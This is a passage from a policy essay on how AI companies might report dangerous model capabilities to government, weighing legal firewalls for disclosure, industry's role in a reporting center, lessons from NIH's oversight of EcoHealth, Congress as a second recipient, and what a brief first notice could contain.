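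The firewalls would probably encourage reporting, but they could also let a company disclose a danger, release the model anyway and face no consequences. They should protect reporting without protecting whatever the company does next. Hersman would also let companies help govern the center. The companies have expertise the government needs, but NIH's record with its own projects is a reason to keep them out of decisions about their own models.

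Biology never had an ideal recipient for its reports either. NIH took nearly two years to ask EcoHealth for its overdue report. A second recipient would make such neglect less likely. Congress, which can already see the Select Agent Program's confidential reports, could be that recipient.

The company could reduce some of its legal risk by keeping the first notice short. It could name the model, the threshold and the test, state who can use the model and where the weights are, and leave out everything the model wrote. Such a notice would probably contain little that export-control law restricts, and would give officials enough information to arrange a secure way to receive the rest.
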